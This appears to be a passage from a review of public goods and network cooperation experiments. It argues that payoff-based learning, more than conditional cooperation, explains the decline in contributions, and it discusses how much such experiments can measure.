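Contributions decline in public goods experiments, and the usual explanation is conditional cooperation, in which people start generously but contribute less after meeting free riders. Burton-Chellew and West dispute this in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021), arguing that many players begin confused about the game and learn from their own earnings that contributing costs them money.

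This explanation predicts how fast contributions should fall. A player learns easily if its own choice accounts for much of the variation in its payoff, and slowly if other people's contributions drown out the effect. For r below G, Burton-Chellew and West measure a player's influence as

(1 − r/G) / [(1 − r/G) + (r/G)(G − 1)].

The numerator is what a player loses by contributing one unit, and the second term in the denominator is the most the others can add to that player's payoff. With r/G = 0.4, influence is 43% in a group of three and 12% in a group of twelve.

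A "black box" experiment tested the prediction. Players put virtual money into the box and saw what came back, without knowing that other people were involved, so they could not have been imitating or reciprocating. With 43% influence, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. With 11% or 12% influence, contributions ended just above 50%.

Burton-Chellew and West then analysed 237 published public goods games with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. The decline was faster where players had more influence over their own payoffs, and where they could see their groupmates' payoffs. Within a group, a defector always earns more than a cooperator, and players who see the others' earnings can learn this immediately. The faster decline with visible payoffs is some of the best evidence that people use others' success as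 a guide, as the copying rules assume.

Games with r above G can separate the two kinds of learning. In these games, contributing raises a player's own earnings, but a defector still earns more than a cooperator in the same group. People who copy successful groupmates should therefore stop contributing, while people who learn from their own payoffs should contribute more. In ten such games, contributions began at 66%, and the change over time was more positive where players had more influence. This is only thin evidence for learning from one's own payoff, because influence was at most 11% and contributions changed little.

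Later experiments support the same conclusion. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) gave 616 participants in Switzerland information about either others' decisions or their own payoffs, which most experiments show together. They concluded, in the words of their title, that *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022) reports learning even in groups of twelve, and even when the other members were computers that played at random. An earlier study, *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (2015), reports that conditional cooperation disappears when the consequences of cooperating are clearer to players.

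Learning from one's own payoff cannot fully explain cooperation on networks. In the game of Rand and colleagues, the influence formula reduces to 1/(1 + b/c), which is 33% at b/c = 2 and 14% at b/c = 6. A higher benefit should therefore slow the decline, as it did. But the formula includes neither k nor shuffling, and Rand and colleagues found that both affected cooperation. A learner on a fixed ring might still discover that cooperating raises their payoff if their neighbours reciprocate. These experiments cannot rule out this combination of the two explanations.

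"Copy successful neighbours" is therefore a poor literal description of how people behave. They respond to payoffs, but their own earnings and their neighbours' choices seem to matter at least as much as their neighbours' earnings.

### What an experiment can measure

An experiment can show whether cooperation differs between two networks, or between fixed and changing neighbours, when people and payoffs are otherwise alike. Because people on the same network influence one another, the number of independent groups limits how small a difference the experiment can detect. Suri and Watts make this point about an experiment by Cassar (2007), who had three groups of 18 on each of three networks and reported less cooperation on the small-world network. Groups that start with high cooperation tend to maintain it, and most of the reported difference was present in the first twenty rounds.

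Experiments of this kind can't measure a fixation probability. Wang and Su and the other theorists ask whether one cooperator takes over slightly more often than 1/N. Distinguishing 1.1% from 1% in groups of 100, with a standard error of half the difference, would take about 40,000 groups, or four million people. In a well-mixed population of 100, a takeover by chance also takes about 10,000 copying steps on average, or around 100 rounds in which everybody updates once. Cassar's experiment, one of the longest above, lasted 80 rounds. The theory also starts with one cooperator, whereas about 70% of the students in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment cooperated in the first round.

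Neither strategy can take over for good when players explore, meaning that they sometimes switch strategies spontaneously. If cooperators defect spontaneously 5.1% of the time, there is only a 28% chance that a group of 24 cooperators will all cooperate in the next round. The closest thing that can be measured is which strategy is more common in the long run.

The effect of triangles in the public goods game would be natural to test, because the theory predicts that the same r can favour cooperation on one network and defection on another with the same number of neighbours. Under death-birth updating, with about 100 players and groups of five, cooperation needs r above roughly 3.3 on a kagome lattice and 3.8 on a square one. An experiment would have to set r between those values, where the predicted advantage of either strategy is small, and use pools that reach people two steps away. If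 players also weighed their own payoffs, both thresholds would rise, and the chosen r could be too low for cooperation on either network.
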